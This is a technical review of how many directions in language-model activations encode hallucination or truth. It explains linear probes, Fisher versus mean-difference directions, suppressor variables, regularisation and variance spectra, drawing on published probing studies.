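# How many directions in a language model's activations encode hallucination, and whether linear probes depend on one

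## Hallucination probes and the four meanings of "one direction"

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that is false or that the material they were given does not support. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Since about 2023, many groups have found that a probe, a very simple classifier given only these numbers, can often separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. Few people now dispute that probes work, at least on the benchmarks used to train them. It is still unclear how the information they pick up is arranged inside the model. Researchers usually ask whether the signal lies along one direction, in a subspace of a few dimensions, or across hundreds.

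The number of directions matters in practice. If the signal lies along one known axis, a few labelled examples are enough to find it, and changing activations along that axis is the obvious way to change the model's behaviour. Both tasks are harder if the signal is spread over many axes, or over different axes for different kinds of error.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has one vector for each token, called the activation or hidden state, and the layer adds something to it. This vector has 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2 model, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. An activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a unit vector in the same space. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives a single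 number.

A linear probe computes a score from the activation *h*:

s = w · h + b

Here *w* holds one weight per coordinate and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts the score into a probability and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. With four thousand weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and most of them partly fit noise. The standard remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of *w* to the training loss and so discourages large weights that only a few examples support.

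Aiersilan (2026) uses a typical method in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. He took 400 prompt-and-answer texts per dataset, about half of them truthful, ran each through the model once, and recorded the activation at the answer's last token in every layer. He then trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the texts, using 10% for validation and 20% for testing. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best linear probe was at layer 13 of 32 and scored 0.914. Scores like this call for some caution because the test set has only 80 examples and reporting the best of 33 layers tends to inflate the result slightly.

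The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe separates hallucinated examples from correct ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe carries information but its direction is reversed. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so it needs no threshold and is unaffected by the constant *b* or the length of *w*.

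### Two ways to get examples, three things to label

In the paired-example setting, a benchmark supplies a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt. The researcher appends each answer to the prompt, runs the model over the text without having it generate anything, and records the activation. Some papers call this teacher forcing. In the generated-answer setting, the model writes its own answer, and a person or a second model judges whether it is a hallucination.

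Paired examples are cleaner than generated answers because they hold the topic fixed, contain equal numbers of each class, and come already labeled. But the model being probed didn't write the answers, and the wrong ones may differ from the right ones in other ways. In HaluEval, a benchmark common in this literature, language models wrote the hallucinated answers, so a probe might partly detect writing style. A deployed detector would face answers that the probed model generated itself. The labels for these answers are only as accurate as the judge that assigns them, and the share of hallucinations depends on how capable the model is.

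Results from one setting may not hold in the other. Aiersilan also tested detectors that sample several fresh answers and measure how much they disagree. None scored above 0.541 on paired examples, which he attributes to the fact that the sampled answers do not depend on the prepared answer that carries the label. In a small pilot, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found that a probe direction learned from paired examples did no better than chance on answers the model had written itself.

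Then there is the label. Papers that all speak of "truthfulness" or "hallucination" may be labelling any of these:

- A false statement. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false whoever wrote it and whatever came before it. FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, also belongs here.
- A wrong answer to a question, as in TruthfulQA, where the incorrect answers imitate errors that people make.
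- A claim that a given source does not support. FaithDial, a benchmark of information-seeking dialogue, concerns whether a reply is faithful to the knowledge supplied with it. A reply can be true of the world and still fail.

The differences matter. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explicitly excludes question answering, on the grounds that "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. A probe for false statements and a probe for unfaithful replies could each score 0.95 on their own data and still be unrelated.

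### Where the "truth direction" came from

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published the classifier that most later papers cite as their starting point. They trained it to tell true statements from false ones using activations from OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, at five layers from the 16th to the 32nd. To check that it had not merely learned a subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on one left out. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) both correctly describe the classifier as a neural network with three hidden layers, though some later papers, including one by Lee and colleagues, call it a logistic regression. Because the network was nonlinear, the work showed that activations carry information about truth, but not that the information lies along a line.

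Linear probes arrived in the same period. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs and trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B (attention heads move information between token positions). Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then added multiples of the directions they had found to the activations of a few dozen heads while the model generated answers. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%, as judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3 model.

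Li and colleagues also trained a second probe in the best head, forcing its weight vector to be at right angles to the first. It still beat chance, and they concluded that truth lies "not only in a single direction but in a subspace". But a second probe can beat chance without finding a second independent piece of information. Suppose the two classes form clouds of the same shape, shifted apart. The best weight vector usually isn't parallel to the line joining the two averages, because it tilts away from directions where the clouds are wide. Part of the shift is then at right angles to that vector, and a second probe will pick it up, even though the first already separates the classes as well as any linear classifier can.

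Marks and Tegmark made the fullest case for a truth direction. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and recorded activations from three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the two larger models (13B and 70B), true and false statements separated visibly along the top two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. But they had built these datasets to vary in little except truth, which made truth much more likely to dominate the variance. The axes of separation also did not always match. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. City statements and their negations separated along roughly perpendicular axes in some layers of the 13B model and along aligned axes in later layers.

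Marks and Tegmark also compared ways of choosing the direction, including logistic regression and the mean difference, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones and needs no fitting. For the larger models, the two directions classified new data about equally well. Their effects differed when Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations for false statements, to see whether the model would label those statements true. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones). With directions learned from city statements and tested on Spanish–English word pairs, the scores in the 13B model were 0.77 for the mean difference and 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70B model they were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

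For some time, no one had explained why a model would learn such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed one way a model could learn it. They trained a toy one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear next to true ones and false next to false, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

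### Every linear probe uses one direction

Every linear hallucination probe literally depends on a single direction, that of its weight vector *w*. AUROC ignores the vector's length and the constant *b*, so the direction alone determines the probe's AUROC. Moving an activation at right angles to *w* doesn't change its score. Removing the part of each activation that lies along *w* gives every example the same score, *b*, so this probe's AUROC falls to exactly 0.5. All of this would be equally true of a probe trained on random labels, because it follows from the score being a dot product plus a constant.

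A single direction can separate hallucinated answers from correct ones even when the signal is spread across many coordinates. Suppose a hundred independent, normally distributed coordinates are each 0.2 standard deviations higher on average for hallucinated answers. Any one coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. Their sum, which is a projection onto a single direction, separates the two classes by two standard deviations and gives an AUROC of 0.92. The same signal can be called one-dimensional, because the difference between the class means is a single direction, or hundred-dimensional, because a hundred coordinates contribute to it.

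Four questions do have answers that depend on the model:

1. Does one easily named axis, such as the first principal component or the mean difference, do as well as the full probe?
2. How many dimensions does the best probe draw on?
3. How many dimensions affect the model's output?
4. Does one direction serve all kinds of hallucination?

An easily named axis is one that can be computed without fitting a classifier, such as the first principal component, which needs no labels, or the mean difference, which needs only two averages. To test such an axis, we project the activations onto it and compare the resulting AUROC with the full probe's. If they match, detection takes very little compute. If the axis does worse, the signal may need several directions or just a different single one. For example, multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance gives the Fisher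 direction, which is still a single axis. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction when data is unlimited and both classes have the same covariance.

The number of dimensions the best probe uses depends on the choice of axes. If the first axis lies along the probe's weight vector *w*, the number is one. In the model's own coordinates it is typically thousands, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty gives nearly every coordinate some weight. Researchers usually train the classifier on only the first *k* components of an ordered set and find the *k* at which the AUROC stops rising. Principal components, ordered by variance, can give a very different *k* from partial least squares (PLS) components, which are chosen for their covariance with the labels. The number of labelled examples also affects the result, because extra dimensions give a probe more noise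 to fit.

Whether a direction affects the model's output is a separate question, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Classification accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information. In the standard example, Marks and Tegmark's two directions for the 13B model were nearly equal as classifiers but had very different effects on what the model wrote. Testing for such effects requires intervention, which means changing the activations while the model runs and observing the output. Deleting a direction from stored activations and retraining the probe shows what the probe can still find, but does not measure the model's behaviour.

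The last question is whether different datasets and labels yield the same direction. Researchers test this by training a probe on one dataset and scoring it on another, or by measuring the angle between the directions that two datasets yield. A model might have one direction that works well for detecting false statements about cities and another, perpendicular to it, that works well for detecting unfaithful replies in a dialogue. A researcher who studied these datasets separately would report a single direction each time, but would report two after pooling them.

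Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from conflating these questions. Lee and colleagues describe a signal dominated by a single mean shift, while Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, describe a subspace of two to eight dimensions. The two papers use some of the same models and the same main benchmark, and differ mostly in what they count. Both find that a direction learned on one dataset transfers badly to others.

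### Two studies that recur

These two papers supply a large part of the quantitative evidence, so their designs are worth setting out once.

| | Lee and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | February 2026, since revised |
| Main models | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all base models | 11 models from 124M to 14B parameters: three GPT-2 sizes, and instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models |
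| Data | TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000), FaithDial (5,848) | Mainly TruthfulQA (817 questions); also SciQ, CommonsenseQA, FEVER and HaluEval |
| Label | Factual or hallucinated, as each benchmark defines it | Correct or incorrect answer |
| Setting | Paired examples, last token | Paired examples, last token |
| Probe | Logistic regression, strong L2 penalty | Logistic regression, weaker L2 penalty |
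| Cross-validation | 5 folds, stratified by label | 5 folds, grouped by question |

Cross-validation means splitting the data into parts (folds), then testing on each part in turn after training on the others. The last row of the table doesn't show a difference in how the folds were made, which could affect the count. TruthfulQA offers several correct and several incorrect answers to each question, and some of them are close paraphrases. Cho and colleagues keep all the answers to a question in the same fold, so no test answer has a near-duplicate in the training data. Lee and colleagues balance the classes across folds but do not say whether they keep each question's answers together. The 4,135 examples come from a benchmark of 817 questions, or about five answers per question. If answers to the same question are split across folds, a probe with thousands of free weights could score higher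 because it was trained on paraphrases of test answers. A projection onto the difference of two averages could gain much less this way. Any such leak would probably widen the gap between one direction and the full probe in Lee and colleagues' results, though nobody has measured by how much.

Lee and colleagues test three models on three datasets, and the averages they report are usually over all nine combinations. For each combination, they use the layer where the probe performs best. They repeat the detection test, but not the geometric analysis, on 25 models of up to 70B parameters. Answer length alone predicts their labels poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.61, so the probes are not just measuring length.

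Cho and colleagues test a wide range of models, so their study is the better source on whether a dimension count holds across sizes and families. However, every model below 1B parameters is a base model and every larger one is instruction-tuned, so their results cannot separate the effect of size from that of tuning. They also distinguish three measures that other papers tend to merge: the dimension of the surface on which the activations lie, whatever their labels; the dimension of the subspace that best separates correct from incorrect answers; and the number of dimensions in which swapping values between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. Only the last two concern correctness. The second corresponds to the question about the best probe, and the third to the question about the model's output.

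## Theory: why the direction of most variance need not separate the classes best

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, but a probe needs a direction along which hallucinated and correct answers are far apart relative to the spread within each group. A direction can have high variance and barely separate the classes, as a two-dimensional example can show.

### Separation and AUROC

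The average activation is μ₁ for hallucinated answers and μ₀ for correct ones, and the mean difference is δ = μ₁ − μ₀. The within-class covariance Σ is a matrix whose diagonal entries are each coordinate's variance among answers of the same class. Its other entries measure how strongly two coordinates rise and fall together within a class. The theory assumes that both classes have the same Σ.

Along a direction *u*, the class averages are u · δ apart, and the standard deviation within each class is √(uᵀΣu). The separation is the ratio of the two, which statisticians call Cohen's d:

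d(u) = (u · δ) / √(uᵀΣu)

Now suppose the scores in each class follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Draw one hallucinated and one correct answer at random and subtract the second score from the first. The result is also normal. Its mean is the gap between the classes, and its variance is twice that of a single score. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, a separation of 2 gives 0.92 and a separation of 3 gives 0.98.

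Real activations fit this formula only roughly. Lee and colleagues report separations along the mean difference that average about 1.5. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.86 for that separation, and they measured 0.83. Their tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

### The Fisher direction

To find the direction with the largest d, first rescale the space so that the within-class noise has the same variance in every direction. This operation is called whitening, and it multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2). In the whitened space only the gap matters, so the best direction runs straight from one class average to the other. Translated back into the original coordinates, it becomes the Fisher direction:

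w = Σ⁻¹δ, with separation d = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the classifier with the lowest possible error rate puts a threshold on this projection. Dobriban and Wager (2015) start from this standard result in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*.

The Fisher direction points the same way as δ whenever δ is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that noise along δ is uncorrelated with noise at right angles to it. If the noise is equally large in all directions, this holds for every δ. The earlier example of a hundred independent coordinates was of this kind, which is why adding them up was optimal. There is no reason to expect activations with thousands of correlated coordinates to satisfy this condition.

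### A two-dimensional example

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Let δ = (1.5, 0), so the class averages differ only in the first coordinate. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The classes are equally common.

The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). The gap along it is still 1.5. The variance of x₁ − 0.8x₂ within a class is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and the separation is 1.5/0.6 = 2.5.

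Principal component analysis uses the pooled data from both classes. Pooling adds the variance between the class averages, 0.75² = 0.5625, to the variance of the first coordinate, bringing it to 2.5625.

| Direction | Unit vector | Share of pooled variance | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 61% | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 1) | 39% | 0 | 0.50 |
| First principal component | (0.82, 0.58) | 83% | 0.92 | 0.74 |
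| Second principal component | (0.58, −0.82) | 17% | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| Fisher direction | (0.78, −0.62) | 22% | 2.50 | 0.96 |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the directions overlap; only the two principal components divide the variance between them.

The first principal component has most of the variance but the lowest AUROC of any direction that carries signal. It points along the long axis of each class's cloud, where both coordinates rise together and the classes overlap heavily. The second component points along the narrow axis. The class means are closer together in that direction (0.87 apart, against 1.22 along the first), but the spread within each class shrinks by a larger factor, so the second component separates the classes better.

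Recording the second coordinate in millimetres instead of centimetres, which multiplies it by ten, makes the contrast starker. The best linear probe still scores 0.96, because it can divide that coordinate's weight by ten. But the first principal component now holds 99% of the variance and has an AUROC of 0.50, while the second holds 1% and has an AUROC of 0.96. A variance share therefore depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Lee and colleagues, for example, standardise every coordinate before training their probes, which changes the principal components without changing how well an ideal linear classifier could separate the classes.

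### How a coordinate with no signal helps

The second coordinate, x₂, has an AUROC of 0.50 on its own, but adding it to the probe raises the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.96. It helps because it contains a noisy copy of the error in the first coordinate, x₁. When x₁ is high, the answer may be hallucinated or the shared noise may be high. If x₂ is also high, shared noise is the more likely explanation, so the probe lowers its score.

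Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so knowing a patient's age helps a doctor judge whether a reading is abnormal, even though age doesn't predict the disease on its own.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-feature Gaussian problem of the same form as the example above. If the noise correlation is c and the two standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the best weight on the suppressor is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on the informative feature. With c = 0.8 and equal standard deviations, this gives the −0.8 found above. The paper also shows that the suppressor scores as important on two common tests of a feature's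 importance, setting its weight to zero and shuffling its values. A neuron with a large weight in a hallucination probe may therefore contain no information about hallucination by itself.

A probe's weight vector shows what the probe reads. Multiplying it by the covariance of the data, Σ, gives what neuroimaging researchers call the activation pattern, which shows where the classes differ. The suppressor gets exactly zero in this pattern. For the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹δ, the multiplication gives δ, the difference between the class means.

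Marks and Tegmark worry about this tilt because they want to find the direction along which a model represents truth. If another feature varies in the dataset and its direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression's weight vector tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from that feature. This improves classification but misleads a researcher who takes the weight vector for the truth direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also distinguishes the line joining the two classes from the line perpendicular to the best boundary.

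Marks and Tegmark apply the Σ⁻¹ correction only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, and use the plain mean difference everywhere else. The toy example shows why. Suppose a new dataset has the same δ but no correlation between the coordinates. The probe (1, −0.8) now subtracts noise unrelated to the first coordinate, and its AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.80. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the AUROC falls to 0.73. The mean difference has an AUROC of 0.86 at all three correlations. Some of a probe's gain in accuracy over the mean difference may therefore depend on noise correlations specific to its training set.

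### One difference in means, several directions to read

The signal in the example is one-dimensional in the sense that the class averages differ along one axis. Removing that axis leaves only the second coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.50. But a probe restricted to the axis where the averages differ reaches only 0.86, while a probe using both dimensions reaches 0.96. The better principal component alone gives 0.89, so both components are needed to reach 0.96 as well.

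In an activation with 4,096 coordinates, noise along δ could be correlated with noise in hundreds of other directions. The best probe would then give weight to all of them. A researcher who added components one at a time would see the AUROC keep rising over many components, even though the class averages differed in only one direction. So a rising curve doesn't by itself show that a model has several separate signals of hallucination. The extra components may carry signals of their own, or they may only help to cancel noise. Testing whether each component separates the classes on its own can distinguish these roles, but a principal component usually mixes them, as both components do in the toy example.

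### Why Σ is hard to estimate

In practice, Σ is not known exactly and must be estimated from the labelled examples. For 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With *n* examples, subtracting the two class averages leaves at most n − 2 independent directions of variation. Aiersilan trained each probe on 280 texts, so an estimate of Σ from his data would have zero variance along more than 3,800 independent directions. Such a matrix has no inverse, so Σ⁻¹δ cannot be computed.

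With somewhat more examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix Σ can be inverted, but the inverse is unreliable. By chance, the estimate far understates the variance in some directions. Inverting Σ divides by these variances, so the directions it underestimates most get the largest weights. *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (2020) identifies noise in the covariance estimate as a main problem for this kind of classifier in high dimensions.

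Logistic regression never computes Σ, but too few examples cause problems for it as well. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied when unpenalised logistic regression has a solution. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up always improves the fit, so no finite weights are optimal. For Gaussian data with balanced labels that are pure noise, this happens when the number of dimensions exceeds about half the number of examples. A real signal makes the classes easier to separate, so fewer dimensions are enough. With 4,096 dimensions, even random labels would be perfectly separable if there were fewer than about 8,200 examples.

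Lee and colleagues' training folds for TruthfulQA hold about 3,300 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates, so a linear probe can generally separate the classes perfectly. The weights of an unregularized logistic probe then grow without limit during training. The probe can still be useful, because AUROC depends on the direction of the weight vector and not its length. Marks and Tegmark note that this direction converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes, but many other directions also fit the training data perfectly.

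Dobriban and Wager give formulas for how much accuracy is lost through estimation when there are many dimensions and examples. The table applies them to a 4,096-dimensional version of the toy example. Half of the dimensions have within-class variance 1.8 and half 0.2, matching the long and short axes of the toy clouds. The gap between the class averages still has length 1.5, but is spread at random over all the dimensions. If the class averages and variances were known exactly, the mean difference and the Fisher direction would again score 0.86 and 0.96. The last column gives the results when a constant λ, set to its best value, is added to every variance before inverting.

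| Labelled examples | Estimated mean difference | Estimated Fisher direction | Fisher direction with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 40,960 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 8,192 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 4,551 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 2,048 | 0.66 | No inverse | 0.68 |

With 4,551 labels, the direction that is best in theory does worse than the crude mean difference, but adding λ makes it better than the mean difference. With 2,048 labels, none of these directions works well, because even the estimate of δ is mostly noise.

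Real activations must be easier to separate than those in this toy example. With 280 labels, the mean difference would score about 0.56 in the toy example, whereas Aiersilan's best probe scored 0.914 on TruthfulQA. The real signal is either much stronger or, more plausibly, concentrated in far fewer than 4,096 directions.

### What L2 penalties and shrinkage do

An L2 penalty limits how much a probe can rely on directions with very little variance. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out the effect for linear regression, where each principal component gets the weight

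weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a component with tiny variance can get a very large weight from a chance covariance with the label. The penalty adds λ/n to the denominator, so the denominator can't fall below that value. This shrinks the weights of low-variance components toward zero but barely changes the weights of high-variance ones.

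The formula also explains why a probe can give a minor component more weight than a major one. Linear regression on two class labels recovers the Fisher direction, which in the two-dimensional example gives the second principal component 3.5 times the weight of the first. Too strong a penalty would remove this useful emphasis on the second component along with the noise. As λ grows without limit, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the label, which for two classes is the mean difference, and logistic regression has the same limit. The penalty moves the probe between the Fisher direction as estimated from the data and the mean difference, and the best setting depends on the number of labelled examples.

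Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by predicting people's years of birth from its 4,096-dimensional activations on 8,000 prompts, with an 80/20 split between training and held-out data. The unpenalised probe's squared error was 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on the held-out data, where always guessing the average year would give an error of about 1. A penalised probe fitted the training data much less closely, with an error of 0.27, but predicted the held-out data better, with an error of 0.28. The experiment didn't study hallucination, but many hallucination studies have a similar ratio of labels to dimensions.

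Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with hallucination labels. Unpenalised logistic regression averaged 0.928 over their nine combinations, and strongly penalised regression averaged 0.952. Whitening the activations before fitting the penalised probe cut the average to 0.790. Whitening would make the problem easier if Σ were known exactly, but with an estimated Σ it scales up noisy, low-variance directions until they have the same variance as the others, and the penalty then shrinks all directions equally.

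Shrinkage adjusts the covariance estimate. The usual method, from Ledoit and Wolf, blends the estimated Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. Lee and colleagues computed the Fisher direction from a covariance matrix shrunk this way and got 0.920. That closes about 73% of the gap between the mean difference and their best single-layer probe, and they conclude that the gap is mostly due to the difficulty of estimating Σ.

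Most of the gap is better explained by correlated noise, which a probe can exploit once its estimate of Σ is good enough. The gap would exist even if Σ were known perfectly, as it does in the toy example. The paper's terminology obscures this. One table labels the plain mean-difference projection "Fisher", and the text calls it the optimal one-dimensional classifier, which it would be only if noise along δ were uncorrelated with noise in the directions orthogonal to δ. The shrunken Fisher direction is also a single direction, and it does much better than the mean difference.

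The remaining 0.03 is the gap between the shrunken Fisher direction and L2-penalised logistic regression. Both probes are linear and use a single direction each, so the logistic regression direction must be better. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be because the data aren't normally distributed, in which case the Fisher direction need not be the best. Their data show little sign that a curved boundary would improve on logistic regression, since a small neural network trained on the same activations came within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression in every combination.

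## Variance spectra: how much the leading components hold

In several studies, researchers estimate the dimension of a truth or hallucination signal without training a classifier. They run principal component analysis on a set of vectors and examine the variance spectrum, which lists each component's share of the total variance, largest first. In other studies, researchers measure the share along a direction they already have. Published shares range from about 0.5% to 69%, and much of that range comes from differences in which vectors the researchers analyzed.

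### What researchers decompose

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose half of the statements are true, and each activation is the sum of three uncorrelated parts, each in its own dimensions. The topic of the statement contributes a variance of 80. Truth adds +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one along a single direction, which contributes a variance of 1. Everything else, such as wording, contributes 19. The truth direction separates the classes perfectly, and nothing else in the activation depends on the label.

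| Vectors decomposed | What they contain | Share along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, minus the overall average | topic 80, truth 1, rest 19 | 1% |
| Activations minus their topic's average | truth 1, rest 19 | 5% |
| Averages of 100 true and 100 false statements per topic, minus the topic's average | truth 1, rest 0.095 | 91% |
| True-minus-false differences within pairs on the same topic | truth 4, rest 38 | 10% |
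| Deviations of false statements from the average true statement | truth 4, topic 80, rest 19 | 4% |

Subtracting the topic's average removes the topic variance of 80. Averaging 100 statements then divides the leftover variance of 19 by 100, and centring the two class averages on their midpoint halves it again. The truth variance stays the same, so its share would approach 100% with more statements per topic. Subtracting one statement in a pair from the other also cancels the topic, but the truth gap is always 2 (4 when squared) and the two leftover variances add up to 38.

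Principal component analysis normally begins by centring the vectors, or subtracting their average, which causes a problem for the last two rows. The truth part is the same in every pair, so centring deletes it and its share falls from 10% to zero. The same happens with deviations from the average true statement. To keep the truth part, a researcher has to skip centring or flip the sign of half the differences at random.

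All five rows describe the same one-dimensional signal, so a 91% share can count as evidence for a single direction, and a 1% share as evidence against one, only if both come from the same row.

### Topic averages: one dimension, then two

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) published the best-known spectrum in this literature in *Truth is Universal*. They wanted to explain Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's finding that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on affirmative statements, didn't work on statements containing "not".

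Bürger and colleagues used six sets of statements: locations of cities, Spanish–English translations, chemical symbols, classes of animals, home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. Each set had between 164 and 1,496 statements, labelled true or false, and each had a negated twin. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct read the statements one at a time, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token in layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Then they processed the activations in three steps:

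1. Subtract each set's average, which removes differences of topic and sentence structure.
2. Average the true statements and the false statements in each set separately. Six topics give twelve vectors for each type of statement.
3. Run principal component analysis on these averages.

In the third row of the table above, the first component held about 60% of the variance for affirmative statements, and the others held far less. When negated statements were added, it took the first two components together to hold more than 60%. In the raw activations, the same two components held only about 10%.

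A simple model explains the second dimension. Bürger and colleagues approximate each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average of the statement's set, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The two vectors are estimated by least squares. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but among negated ones it runs the opposite way, towards the false statements. The first principal component was almost parallel to t_G (cosine similarity 0.98) and the second to t_P (0.97).

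The model predicts when a probe will fail on negation. The gap between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore uses the direction t_G + t_P, whose dot product with the negated gap is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it scores the false ones higher.

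Although the spectrum has two dimensions, projection onto t_G alone separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues built a detector on this projection and used a polarity direction only to adjust the threshold. They tested it on replies the model wrote in role-playing scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie. On 104 unambiguous replies, the detector was right 94% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression trained on the same simple statements.

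The researchers then looked for a third dimension by adding statements joined with "and", statements joined with "or", and German translations, but no third component stood out. They found a similar two-dimensional structure in five other models, including LLaMA3-8B base and Gemma-2-27B-Instruct.

The baseline for the 60% is 17%, the share the first component would hold if every topic had its own truth direction, perpendicular to the others and equally long. With equal numbers of true and false statements, subtracting the set's average makes the false average the mirror image of the true one, so the twelve vectors for affirmative statements span at most six dimensions. Adding the negated statements gives 24 vectors that span at most twelve dimensions, so the same 17% minimum applies to the first two components together. The result is well above what unrelated topics would give, but much less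 striking than 60% would be if the variance could spread over all 4,096 dimensions.

Averaging also erases any signal that differs between statements on the same topic, and Bürger and colleagues found signs of structure outside their plane. After they projected out both directions, a linear classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities. The direction it learned didn't carry over to other topics, which suggests that it used features specific to cities. But when they added conjunctions to the training data, the learned direction carried over to conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics, so the spectrum had missed some shared structure. They describe the truth subspace as at least two-dimensional.

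The count also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, applied the same measure at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P held about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each held about 33%. By layer 16, t_G held the larger share and t_P's share was falling. They conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

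Bürger and colleagues' probes behaved as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10, where t_P is the longer vector, a probe trained on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. Someone who ran the same analysis only on a later layer might well have reported a single truth dimension.

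### Raw activations: small shares, good separation

The shares are much smaller without centring by topic and averaging. Lee and colleagues report that the direction of the mean difference between hallucinated and factual answers accounted for under 3% of the total variance in every combination of model and dataset, even though the two classes were well separated along it.

Hallucination accounts for only part of the variance along the mean difference, which also includes the spread within each class. With balanced classes and a separation of d standard deviations, the gap between the classes accounts for (d²/4)/(1 + d²/4) of this variance. Lee and colleagues' average separation of about 1.5 gives 36%, so the gap makes up roughly 1% of the total variance at most. A principal component analysis of their raw activations would mainly capture other variation.

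3% isn't negligible in a space this large, though. An average direction among 4,096 holds 0.02%.

Lee and colleagues also compared the spectra of the two classes on TruthfulQA. The 20 largest variances among factual answers correlated at 0.96 or more with the 20 largest among hallucinated ones, which they take as evidence that the classes differ in their averages and not in their spread. This evidence is weak because both lists run from largest to smallest and probably fall steeply, so they would correlate strongly in almost any case. Two classes can also have identical spectra but vary along different directions.

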